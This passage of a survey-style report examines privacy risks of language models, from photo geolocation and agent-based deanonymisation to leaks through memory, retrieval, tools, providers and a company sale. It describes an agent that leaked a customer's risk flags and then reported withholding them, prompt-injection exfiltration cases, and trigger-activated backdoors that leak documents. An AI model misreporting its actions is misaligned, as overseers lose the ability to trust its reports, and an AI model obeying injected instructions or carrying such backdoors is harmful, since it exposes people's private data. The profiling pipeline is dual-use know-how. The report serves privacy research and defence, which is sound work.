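How precisely models can locate a picture depends on the picture. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used 300 images from around the world, and one model placed 49% of them within a kilometre of where they were taken. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models in South Korea, where the best one came within 100 metres for only 3.5% of images. The two results are compatible because the second distance limit was ten times stricter. Captions made a large difference in the Korean test, so what Ana writes under a photo may matter more than what it shows. With a revealing caption,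 the small model GPT-4.1 nano placed 22% of the pictures within a kilometre, up from 3% with the picture alone.

*Not Where You Think* (2026) used 525 ordinary photographs and found that the general look of a scene mainly narrows the search to a broad area, while small distinctive details lead to the exact place. An agent with tools can do more with such details than a model that answers from a single look. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes such an agent and reports that the agent cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Models still make systematic mistakes, and Du and colleagues note that they guess famous landmarks too often.

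A photograph that reveals where it was taken can harm people who aren't in it. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) separates individual risk, where a picture shows an identifiable person and reveals where they were, from household risk, where it reveals a private place such as a home. Household risk lasts longer, and everyone who lives at the address shares it, including those who never posted anything.

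### Putting a name to a pseudonym

Once a model has deduced enough about an anonymous author, an attacker can look for the real person who fits. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It named the right person for 226 users (67%) and the wrong person for 25, and made no guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

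These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. A more realistic test used Anthropic's published interviews with scientists, from which some identifying details had been removed. Out of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers judged the matches by hand because there was no answer key. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had earlier identified six of 24 scientists from the same collection.

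To search through large numbers of accounts, Lermen and colleagues split the work into four steps:

1. A model summarises the identifying details in each account.
2. A program compares embeddings of the summaries and keeps the closest candidates.
3. A model picks the best candidate, and a stronger one checks the match.
4. The attacker accepts only matches above a chosen level of confidence.

They used this method to look for 987 LinkedIn members among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found 45% of them at 99% precision, meaning 99% of its reported matches were right. An older statistical method found 0.1%. People who write more are easier to find. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two communities, the method matched 3% of those who discussed one film in both and 48% of those who discussed ten or more in both, at 90% precision.

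Everyone in these tests had an account to be found, which is unlikely in a real search. Let π be the share of people who do have one. Among them, the attack finds the right account for a share T and names a wrong one for a share W. Among people without an account, it names one anyway for a share F. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 45% and W and F are both 0.5%. If everyone has an account, precision is 99%. If only one person in a hundred has one, precision falls to 47%, so most of the accounts the attacker links to a person belong to somebody else.

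An attacker can respond by accepting only matches with higher confidence. From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to support this estimate, because reaching that precision would require falsely matching no more than about one in a million of the users without a match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such users.

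The models may have memorised Hacker News and Reddit, since Lermen and colleagues suspect that both sites are in most training corpora. But memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the matches, because the same model found more of them when it used more reasoning effort.

### Gathering facts that are already public

A search agent can do harm even with published facts, by collecting them from places that few readers would have visited together.

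Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested this on 30 researchers who had agreed to take part. Their agent started with a name and an employer. It wrote search queries, discarded irrelevant results, read the promising pages and pictures, and updated a list of facts, which it used to write new queries. People checked every fact.

| Who searched | Facts reported per person | Share correct | Time per person |
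|---|---|---|---|
| Five models without web search | 3 to 8 | 0% to 7% | Under half a minute |
| The agent, using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| The agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The first row shows that the models had memorized hardly any of this, so removing these people from the training data would have protected them very little. The other rows are close to a worst case, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because academics have so many papers, staff pages and conference photographs in public view. Ana would probably have a much shorter list.

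Gathered and deduced facts call for different remedies. If a fact was gathered from a page, the person can at least ask the publisher to take the page down, but if it was deduced, there is no page to remove. A deduction may also be wrong, which can cause further harm.

In practice an agent does both. In one example from *Profiling for Pennies*, a student posts a conference's acceptance e-mail with the names blacked out, says it is their first paper, and elsewhere praises the food near campus. The platform displays the student's city, which has only one university. The agent looks up the conference's list of accepted papers, finds the first author from that university, and so learns the student's name.

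The two papers use "aggregation" differently, which matters when merging their lists. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use it for new conclusions drawn from several sources, such as the student's name. In Mireshghallah and Li's table, it covers only facts that are already public, so the student's case would fit better under attribute inference.

### Examples and hidden instructions in a prompt

Some prompts contain information that the person using the system isn't supposed to see. Suppose the clinic wants a model to sort incoming letters by urgency. A developer could use in-context learning instead of fine-tuning, which means putting five old letters in the prompt, each with the correct label, so that the model follows the pattern. A user who gets the model to repeat its prompt, or who reconstructs the prompt from the answers, can then read five patients' letters and any hidden instructions the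 developer added.

According to Du and colleagues, membership inference also works well on such examples because there are so few that each strongly affects the output.

Du and colleagues count in-context learning as a third learning stage, after pre-training and fine-tuning. They reason that the examples in a prompt adapt the model to a task, as training data does, and that attackers can target both through membership inference and extraction. Miranda and colleagues instead list leaks of these examples among threats at inference time. Shanmugarasa and colleagues discuss them under outputs, where the private examples reappear, and Mireshghallah and Li group them with leaks from a model's context.

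Du and colleagues' choice suits someone planning tests, who can run the same attacks on all three kinds of data. For someone choosing a remedy, it is more useful to classify the examples under inference, because they never change the model's parameters. If the clinic replaces the five letters with invented ones, the next answer can't reveal them. Removing a letter from a fine-tuning set doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

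Hidden instructions fit the learning stage less well, since a rule such as "never quote prices" isn't an example to learn from. Stealing them mostly harms the company that wrote them, and it affects personal privacy only if they contain a name or other personal details.

### Victims who appear in no stage

Makhlouf and colleagues record the stage where each attack originates and the stage where someone exploits it. Membership inference, extraction and backdoors all originate at least partly in training. Attribute inference is the only one of their four attacks with the inference stage listed for both origin and exploitation.

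That entry is informative in the daughter's case, because her words enter the system at inference and the provider can protect them there. In the case of Ana, whom a stranger profiles from her forum posts, it shows only when the stranger pasted the text. The system may have held nothing about her before then. Her old posts may also be in the training corpus, but the attack would work equally well on a post she wrote this morning.

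This is why asking whose data each stage holds, the most natural way to use stages, misses people outside the system. The clinic could check every stage carefully and still miss the person whom a receptionist looks up out of curiosity. It is easier to find that person by asking what someone could use the system to do to people outside it.

More than one party could also protect a person from being identified. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and detect scraping, and that model providers watch for attempts at identification. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to six properties of public information, none of which belongs to a particular stage of a model's lifecycle. For example, the information persists, and people can link it across sites.

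Surveys that follow the research literature will give these threats little space. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 5.8% dealt with attribute inference and 0.2% with gathering public facts. Many of the attribute inference papers studied older problems, such as recovering attributes from embeddings.

### Misuse or a privacy risk?

Someone could reply that none of this is a privacy flaw of the model, and that the fault lies with the stranger who uses it. On this view, the model has not revealed anything it was supposed to keep secret. A detective with the same posts would reach the same conclusions, and Lermen and colleagues agree that their models rely on clues a skilled investigator would recognise. The ability to infer what a text leaves unstated also makes the model useful to a doctor or an editor, so a developer can't simply train it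 away.

Much of this is right, and it explains why training-stage defences have so little to offer, but it leaves out how much money and time a model saves. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling their 520 profiles, and they estimate that a model does such work at one-hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. Ana used to be fairly safe because nobody would spend an evening searching for clues about her. Although each clue was always visible, she loses that protection when the search costs a few dollars.

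Providers' choices make some difference too. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to profile their 30 volunteers, it refused every time. Their own agent used the same model and met a refusal for only one volunteer. Providers can evidently build products that decline such requests, but a determined person can get around them. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking attacks like theirs, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

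The word "misuse" also describes a purpose, but the technique can serve others. A provider that infers its customers' illnesses from their questions in order to sell advertising uses the same ability as the stranger. Half of the ten large platforms that Chen, Zhang and colleagues reviewed openly use what their users publish for inference by language models. The stranger clearly fits Du and colleagues' "malicious use" group, but these companies don't obviously fit, because they may be acting within their own terms. A list of privacy risks needs an entry for profiling that doesn't depend on bad intentions, even if a list of model defects can reasonably omit it.

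## Classifying leaks through retrieval, memory, tools and providers

A stranger who profiles Ana from her forum posts uses public text. The clinic's assistant and her daughter's chatbot hold text that Ana never published, and the services around their models can pass it on even if the models have memorised nothing about her.

| Route | Data | Path | Who ends up seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Ana's letter in the clinic's store | The retriever picks it as a close match for a question | A receptionist with no need to know |
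| Memory | A detail from an old chat | The chatbot brings it into a new one | Whoever receives the new text, or shares the account |
| Tools | Anything the agent has read | The agent puts it into an e-mail, a support ticket or a calendar entry | A courier, a customer or the public |
| Side channels | The daughter's conversation | The size and timing of the traffic give the words away | Someone on the same network |
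| Provider | The chat log | Review, theft, a public link, a court order or a sale | Staff, thieves, web users, lawyers or a new owner |

### Documents a user may not read

Matching documents to a question involves no check on who is asking. The clinic's records system may let only Ana's doctor open her letter, but copying the letter into the assistant's store doesn't copy that rule. If the assistant searches through its own account, and that account can open everything, every receptionist who uses the assistant can in effect open everything too.

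The remedy for this leak is the same whichever stage a survey assigns it to. The clinic labels each passage with who may read it, and the system removes those the user may not read before the retriever ranks the rest. Instructing the model to keep patients' letters confidential is much weaker, because any retrieved letter is already in the prompt.

A store can also leak information without releasing any text. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that anyone who sees the retrieval scores, which measure how well each passage matches a query, can carry out membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document is in the store.

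### How much comes out through each channel

A system can use a record internally without showing it to anyone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, therefore measure leaks by the channel through which an attacker sees the data, as well as by the store that holds it. They tested two agents with a memory of past tasks, a retrieval system, and an agent with a tool, running each on five commercial models. The attacker could only type queries, and sent 30 in each of five repetitions.

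The researchers compared the items that a system had selected for its own use with those that the attacker could recover:

| Channel | Queries that revealed at least one item | Queries that revealed every selected item |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, both agents | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | 80% to 98% | 0% to 21% |
| Data that the agent sends to a tool | 27% to 100% | 26% to 100% |
| Data that a tool sends back | 37% to 100% | 36% to 100% |

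The ranges reflect differences between models. With the same tool and the same queries, one model leaked something in about a quarter of attempts and another in all of them, so a clinic that switches models has to retest its assistant.

The ranking of the channels is less reliable. The memory agents held 200 records each, while the other two systems held five items. In the retrieval system, an "item" could be a document's identifier instead of its text. Three of the five models also scored exactly 80% on retrieval, with no variation between repetitions, which suggests that the fixed set of queries affected that figure more than the models did.

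When the researchers removed the explicit requests for private data from the tool queries, the share that leaked anything fell to between 0% and 7%, so the table's results reflect a determined attacker rather than everyday accidents. They also read 200 outputs by hand. In 88, the system reproduced an item exactly, and in another 12 it revealed the sensitive content in other words, which a test that looks only for exact copies would have missed.

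### What a chatbot remembers

Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next. Some save facts about the user in a separate memory, some search old chats, and some do both. Suppose Ana's daughter asks a chatbot about the drug in March and for help with a letter to her employer in June. If the chatbot's draft explains her absences by mentioning her mother's illness, and she sends it without noticing, her employer learns of the illness. Mireshghallah and Li add the case of a chatbot in voice mode that reads a private detail aloud in public.

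*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory were not initiated by users, and that 28% of the entries contained personal information.

For their own study, they audited five commercial services in June and July 2026, using free accounts. They invented two people with about 83 personal facts each, from age to illnesses and debts, and gave the facts unusual values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. The invented users mentioned these facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks, and never asked the chatbot to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chat history, looked at the memory page that each service shows its users, and asked about every fact. In a separate condition, they also deleted the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again.

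| Service | Facts it had saved | Facts visible on the memory page | Answers that still revealed a fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 1% |

The gap between the second and third columns matters because people can't ask a company to delete what they don't know it has. It is also the more reliable of the two main findings. The last column is harder to interpret because it counts answers instead of facts, and a chatbot can guess a relationship status more easily than a rare disease. Guessing doesn't explain everything, though, since ChatGPT still produced one user's ulcerative colitis and work visa. Copilot's rate was 24% in this version of the test but 2% in another, so the figures for single services are unreliable. The sample was also small, with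 two invented people, and 48 hours may have been too short for some deletions to take effect.

In the other version of the test, the user pasted in an e-mail or document that happened to contain a phrase such as "remember", then asked for help with it. Such a phrase can determine what a chatbot saves about its user. Four of the five services saved more facts than in the first version, and the share Copilot saved rose by 25 percentage points. Claude saved half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers, after saving none in the first version.

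In most of this audit, only the account holder saw the answers. That is a loss of control, and it becomes a disclosure if relatives share the account. To test a clear case of disclosure, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write and send e-mails, which the other services would not do unaided. They counted a fact as leaked only if it reached the recipient and had not come up in the current conversation. The leak rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and a home address. The researchers call this a proof of concept. Because the design allowed for hostile prompts, the rate for everyday e-mails may well be lower.

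The 100% figure for memory in the channel study came from research prototypes. When Jarin and colleagues asked the commercial services hostile questions, with only the saved memory in place, roughly 6% to 24% of answers revealed a fact. The rate was lower partly because the services had not saved everything.

### Agents that tell the wrong person

An agent can send private data to the wrong recipient while trying to do its job. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report a joint test of this by the AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and South Korea, with no attacker involved. They sort the failures into five categories:

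- *data awareness*: the agent fails to recognise something that is sensitive anywhere, such as a password
- *audience awareness*: it gives information to the wrong person or channel, even if the information is harmless elsewhere
- *policy compliance*: it breaks an explicit rule about handling or sharing data
- *data minimisation*: it collects or passes on more than the task requires
- *access-boundary awareness*: it opens records or systems that have nothing to do with the task

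One mistake can fall into several categories. If the clinic has a rule against sending diagnoses to couriers, an agent that does so fails on audience, policy and minimisation. The list is most useful for deciding what to fix. For example, narrower permissions would prevent a failure of access boundaries, but they don't help when an agent has good reason to read a letter and then quotes it to the wrong person.

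The institutes wrote 12 office, customer service and personal tasks, such as using predecessors' files to welcome new employees. Each institute built its own test system, with working e-mail, databases and calendars, and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. Another model simulated the user and graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and people checked a tenth of the runs.

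Agents met every correctness and safety criterion in 15.0% to 58.3% of runs, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. However, they met 80% to 100% of the individual safety criteria. The typical failure was therefore one or two mistakes in otherwise decent work, though a single mistake can be enough to expose someone's data.

Agents that did a task well did not necessarily protect confidential information. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to give. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the enquiry perfectly but broke at least one safety criterion every time. The third revealed no confidential information. In a refund task, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then listed them in a message to the customer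 and reported that it had withheld them. A clinic that audits its assistant should therefore read the messages it sent and not rely on its account of them.

Baek and colleagues found that agents were good at spotting obvious secrets such as passwords, but did worse when a user pressured them or when the right answer depended on the setting. Scores also depended on the test system. On Singapore's tasks, 58.3% of the best model's runs were flawless in one institute's system, compared with 35.0% in the other's. A high safety score can also come from incompetence, because an agent that never sends an e-mail can't put private information in it. The graders excluded criteria from the safety score when the agent didn't get far enough to be tested on them. In one group of runs, these made up 19% of all criteria.

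In the channel study, by contrast, ordinary requests leaked almost nothing, but that study used a simple tool and five items of data. The institutes' agents had to read sensitive files and then write to several people, as a real assistant would. The institutes' results are the better guide to accidents at the clinic, and the channel study is more useful for estimating what an attacker could get.

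### When someone manipulates the agent

Attackers can cause the same kind of disclosure deliberately. Mireshghallah and Li use the programmer Simon Willison's list of three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. The clinic's assistant has all three if it reads patients' files, opens letters from outside and sends e-mail. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of attack but makes the assistant less useful.

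One example involves Supabase, a database service. A programmer's agent had full rights to a company's database and read the company's support tickets. An attacker wrote instructions into a ticket, and the agent copied private data from the database into the same ticket, where the attacker could read it. The agent used only permissions it had, so a log of forbidden access attempts would have been empty.

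Tools can also be malicious. Du and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a supposed weather service, once connected to an agent, used the agent's genuine banking tools to find out account balances. Web pages can contain instructions that make a chatbot reveal its saved memories, for instance by hiding those memories in the address of a link.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a patient's condition can appear there even if the final answer leaves it out. Du and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more reasoning tends to make the answer more careful but also produces more text that could leak. Whether this matters for Ana depends on who can read the reasoning, such as the user, the clinic's technicians or the provider's staff.

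### Reading encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a conversation from an eavesdropper, but not the timing or size of the packets that carry them. Many chatbots send their text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an eavesdropper on the user's network can estimate the length of each token from the packet sizes. Language is predictable enough that the eavesdropper can make a good guess at the words from a long series of these lengths.

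Response times can also leak information. Some services save time by having a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one step. If the text is predictable, the large model accepts most of the draft and the answer comes quickly. An attacker who measures response times can estimate how predictable a hidden conversation is, and from that its topic. The timing attack on prompt caches, which exposes the beginning of another customer's prompt, also exploits a feature that saves computation.

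These attacks don't require breaking into the chatbot or the user's computer, so the victim is unlikely to notice them. Only the provider can do much to prevent them, for example by padding packets to the same length, sending several tokens together or not sharing caches between customers. These defenses slow the service somewhat or use more bandwidth. Du and colleagues describe the attacks as research demonstrations, so a risk list should mark them as possible without implying that they are common. For most people, the provider is a more likely source of privacy problems because it has the whole conversation in readable form.

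### What providers do with conversations

How long a provider keeps a chat depends on more than the retention period it advertises. Mireshghallah and Li collected the terms that applied to consumers in September 2025:

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Chats with feedback | Chats that a filter flags or a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days if the user opts out of training, otherwise 5 years | Up to 10 years | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores up to 7 |
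| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat |
| OpenAI | Normally 30 days after the user deletes them | Usable for training despite an opt-out | At least 30 days, with no fixed limit |

The figures are more than a year old, and such terms change quickly. Anthropic, for example, had trained only on chats that users reported to it, but switched to training by default in the month that Mireshghallah and Li were writing. Anyone assessing a provider should read its current terms and note the date. The columns are still a good guide to what to look for, because each has its own rules.

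Feedback is the easiest to overlook. If the daughter has opted out of training but presses the thumbs-up button under an answer, OpenAI's terms let it train on the whole conversation, including the name of the drug. OpenAI also kept temporary chats for up to 30 days. When reviewers at Google have read a chat, the company separates it from the user's account, but that does little to protect Ana if her name is in the text.

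Business customers get better terms, and some can have the provider store nothing at all. The clinic and the daughter may therefore face very different risks when using the same model. The daughter may also be using an app from a small company that passes her questions on to a larger one. She would then be subject to both companies' practices, though she has probably heard of only one. Mireshghallah and Li report that OpenAI offered developers free use of its models in return for sharing such traffic.

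Stored chats can also be stolen or exposed by mistake. A breach at the chatbot service OmniGPT in February 2025 exposed more than 34 million messages. That July, a flaw in Meta's chatbot was reported to let users see other people's prompts and answers. Du and colleagues note that when users deleted a ChatGPT conversation from their history, its public link still worked and it could still appear in search results, although OpenAI later let users control whether search engines could show it.

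A court can overrule both the user and the provider. In May 2025 a US federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. The users were not parties to the case. OpenAI was still contesting the order when Mireshghallah and Li wrote. Conversations with a chatbot also lack the legal confidentiality of Ana's conversations with her doctor, even if the daughter asks the chatbot the same questions.

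Mireshghallah and Li call several of these practices deceptive, but the facts they report are useful even to readers who disagree. A five-year retention period is a risk even if the provider explains it clearly, because the chat will still be stored if there is a breach or a court order in the fourth year.

### Selling the company along with its chats

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The assets it had to sell included its users' conversations.

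According to a press release from California's attorney general, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included chat histories linked to user profiles, IP addresses, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

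The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for a Character.AI sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract of early November. On 16 November, Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises about users' privacy in this contract lapse when the sale closes. The buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after closing. The contract also depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent.

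By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, which Giella lists in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The coalition asked the court to reject the sale, arguing that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the bidder was set up only one day before Character.AI picked it.

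The same bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that the information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chats, and that no accounts of users under 18 will be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

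The company has a point, since someone who has talked to a character for two years would lose it if the data stayed behind. Leaving out the minors' accounts is also a concession, but it can protect only minors the company knows are under 18. Asking adults for consent would have let those who wanted to keep their characters do so. The people users talked about have even less protection. If Ana's daughter had told a "physician" character about the drug, Ana would have no account, no notice of the sale and no setting to change.

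When a provider is sold or fails, its users' data can pass to a new owner without an attack or any involvement of the model. The closest entry in Mireshghallah and Li's classification, direct chat leakage, doesn't list a lawful new owner among those who may see the data. In terms of contextual integrity, the sender, the subject and the information stay the same, but the recipient changes and the old provider's promises lapse. A list of privacy risks therefore needs an entry for this case.

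### Should a survey cover providers?

Mireshghallah and Li treat consent, retention and legal demands as privacy risks in their own right. Most of the other surveys cover little beyond technical attacks. Du and colleagues discuss side channels, memory, tools and reasoning in some detail, but public links are the only provider feature they discuss. Lahjouji and Colaco cover only systems in which a model reads or writes an outside data store, which excludes a company that sells its logs. Shanmugarasa and colleagues fall between Mireshghallah and Li and the more technical surveys, because they warn that a provider can read its users' prompts.

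The narrow limit is reasonable because researchers can repeat an attack, measure it and compare defences, whereas a company can change its terms quickly. A survey that listed Anthropic's retention periods in August 2025 would have been out of date by October. The meaning of a contract also varies between countries, and computer scientists have no special skill in interpreting contracts.

The argument for the wider limit is that technical work doesn't address these harms. Of the papers that Mireshghallah and Li collected, 43.6% concern the direct leakage of chats, but these are mostly about private or decentralised computation. Such methods can keep data from reaching a provider, but they don't help the many people whose chats a company already stores in readable form, where its reviewers, its creditors or a court may see them. Only 2.0% of the papers deal with leaks through agents and retrieved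 context, such as the accidents that the two safety institutes found.

A survey can cover providers without printing terms that will soon be out of date. It could list the questions of who can read a chat, how long each kind of copy lasts, what overrides a deletion, and who gets the data if the company changes hands. It could leave the answers, which change much faster than the questions, to the provider's dated terms. A survey that covers only attacks is still a sound basis for testing the clinic's assistant, but not for choosing a provider.

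## Placing an attack that surveys file at different stages

Some attacks appear under two or three different headings across surveys. This is rarely a mistake, because a weakness often enters a system at one stage and attackers exploit it at another. Authors who list each threat only once must choose between the two stages, and they choose differently. Extraction, leaks from a document store, and backdoors are all classified inconsistently, each for a different reason.

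### Extraction: the same study under two headings

De Maio and colleagues list memorisation as a weakness of the training stage. They list "model inversion", which they define as extracting what a model memorised in pre-training, as a weakness of the inference stage. Under both headings they cite the study in which Carlini and colleagues recovered text from GPT-2. Both placements make sense, because GPT-2 memorised the text during training and the researchers extracted it by running the finished model.

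Listing the GPT-2 study under both model inversion and memorisation distorts the survey's picture of research gaps. De Maio and colleagues chose eight "emerging" threats for close study because too few of four earlier surveys had covered them. Model inversion is one of the eight, and they write that relatively few studies have looked at it in language models. Yet they count memorisation among the widely discussed threats, so the same study is filed under both a neglected topic and a crowded one. They concede in their discussion that researchers often use "leakage", "memorisation" and "inversion" interchangeably, although the words refer to different things.

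Wang and colleagues classify extraction by the attacker's access. It falls under pre-training if the attacker downloads the model and inspects its parameters, and under deployment if the attacker can only send prompts. They too cite one study under both stages, that of Nasr and colleagues, who attacked open models as well as ChatGPT.

The split matters less for Ana than it seems to, because both attackers are trying to extract her forum post from the same parameters. Removing the post from the corpus would have stopped both, so a developer cleaning a corpus can treat Wang and colleagues' two entries as one. A limit on the number of queries stops only the attacker who uses the hosted service, so a company defending a chatbot needs the deployment entry separately.

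### A document store in four surveys

Surveys disagree even more about the clinic's document store:

| Survey | Place | What the entry mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Training data extraction, "in-context learning stage" | Attackers who extract documents through prompt injection, agents or backdoors |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | A scenario for RAG systems, under "knowledge stealing" | Malicious users who write prompts to get documents out |
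| De Maio and colleagues | Deployment, under "dependency risks" | Poisoned documents and insecure components around the model |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | A stage for retrieval and memory | Poisoning, injected instructions, leaks from embeddings, disclosure of sensitive documents |

Du and colleagues treat retrieved documents as examples that a model learns from within the prompt, which explains the heading. But the heading is misleading for the clinic, because no developer trained a model on the letters in the store. A reader who looks up remedies for "training data extraction" may remove duplicates from a training corpus that never contained the letters.

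De Maio and colleagues' placement directs readers to outsiders who tamper with documents or plug-ins, and their entry lists leaked data as a possible result of such an attack. The receptionist who comes across Ana's letter tampered with nothing, so a clinic that relied on this entry would probably miss her. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do mention a user who retrieves documents they should not see. They also warn that a defence against memorisation won't help if retrieval is too permissive, which is the practical reason for distinguishing leaks through memorisation from leaks through retrieval.

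All four placements are defensible because the surveys classify attacks by different criteria. Du and colleagues group them by technique, De Maio and colleagues by the component that fails, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang by where the data is.

### When a backdoor is a privacy attack

Makhlouf and colleagues count backdoors among four representative privacy attacks. Their summary table, though, lists a backdoor's objective as "output manipulation" and its level of leakage as "N/A". They add in the text that a backdoor can leak records if an attacker uses it to trigger extraction.

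Surveys that cover both security and privacy tend to file backdoors under security. Wang and colleagues discuss them as security risks of pre-training and fine-tuning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mark them as threats to integrity, safety and fairness, but not to privacy. Two surveys that cover only privacy, one by Yan and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, list them as privacy attacks.

Scope may explain part of this, since a privacy survey has no security chapter in which to cover backdoors. But some of the backdoors in privacy surveys have little to do with personal data. Li and colleagues describe one whose trigger makes a model misclassify text or write badly. Yan and colleagues argue that manipulated output can harm users' privacy if it contains false information, which is a very broad use of the word "privacy". *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) is more careful,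 stating that most backdoor techniques aim to manipulate outputs but still carry significant privacy risks.

Other researchers have built backdoors whose only purpose is to leak data. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a malicious provider alters a model's parameters before publishing it. When a clinic fine-tunes that model on its letters, the altered parts copy individual letters into the parameters. Each part then switches off so that later training doesn't overwrite the letter it stored. Anyone who obtains the fine-tuned model can read the letters from its parameters. The attack in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) needs less access to the fine-tuned model. Its planted behaviour adapts during fine-tuning, and the attacker then recovers the queries in the victim's private training examples just by prompting.

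*RAGLeak* (2026) describes an attack that leaks documents from a document store. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples. The model then answers normally unless a query contains a trigger, in which case it outputs the retrieved documents in encoded form. The attacker changes neither the retriever nor the store, so a clinic that inspected only those would find nothing wrong.

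A backdoor can also make a model more likely to leak private information it is given. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned four models to adopt an eagerly helpful style only when a prompt began with a trigger word. On a test of whether models share private information only in appropriate contexts, all four behaved normally without the trigger and leaked more with it. Such a model would pass a safety test that didn't include the trigger.

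A backdoor is a way to plant a behaviour, so how to classify it depends on the behaviour. The clinic should list a backdoor that outputs letters as a privacy risk. A backdoor that makes the assistant give dangerous advice is just as serious, but it belongs with the security risks.

### Recording origin and exploitation separately

Much of the disagreement disappears if a list has two fields for stage. Origin is the stage at which information or a weakness enters the system, and exploitation is the stage at which someone uses it. Makhlouf and colleagues record both:

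| | Extraction | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Training and inference | Training and inference | Inference | Training and inference |
| Exploitation | Inference | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| Access | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box | White-box to plant, black-box to trigger |
| Level of leakage | Record | Record | Attribute | N/A |

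With these fields, De Maio and colleagues' entries for memorisation and model inversion become one threat that originates in training and that attackers exploit at inference, so nobody has to choose a single stage for it.

The idea of recording an attack's origin and its stage of exploitation separately is better than this table. Three of the four attacks share an origin and all four share a stage of exploitation, so the two rows separate only attribute inference from the rest. It is also hard to see why extraction should originate partly in inference. Makhlouf and colleagues write that it mainly exploits what a model memorised in training, and an attacker's prompt doesn't create that memorisation. Listing both training and inference as origins makes more sense for backdoors, because they include attacks in which the adversary controls only the prompt.

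The second row has the same value throughout because of which attacks were chosen. In gradient leakage, the attacker reads other people's updates during training. With a data trap, the attacker can read the captured letters from the parameters without running the model. A longer list that included these attacks would have more than one value in that row.

Two fields are not enough to classify *RAGLeak*. Fine-tuning introduces the weakness into the model, but the clinic loads Ana's letter into the store afterwards, perhaps a year later. A list needs a third field for where the data is, so that the origin field can refer to the weakness.

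### What Makhlouf and colleagues measured

Makhlouf and colleagues also ran the four attacks, changing one condition at a time to see what made each attack more successful. They used two versions of membership inference. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Target | What they varied | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference by similarity | Stores of questions and answers | Data set, size of store, share of members, model, embedding model, style of prompt | AUC 0.47 to 0.90 |
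| Membership inference by masking | Stores of medical, financial and scientific text | Model, retriever, number of masked words, number of documents fetched | AUC 0.71 to 1.00 |
| Attribute inference | 525 invented texts, with ten open models | Model size, amount of training data, context length, depth | 37% to 73% correct |
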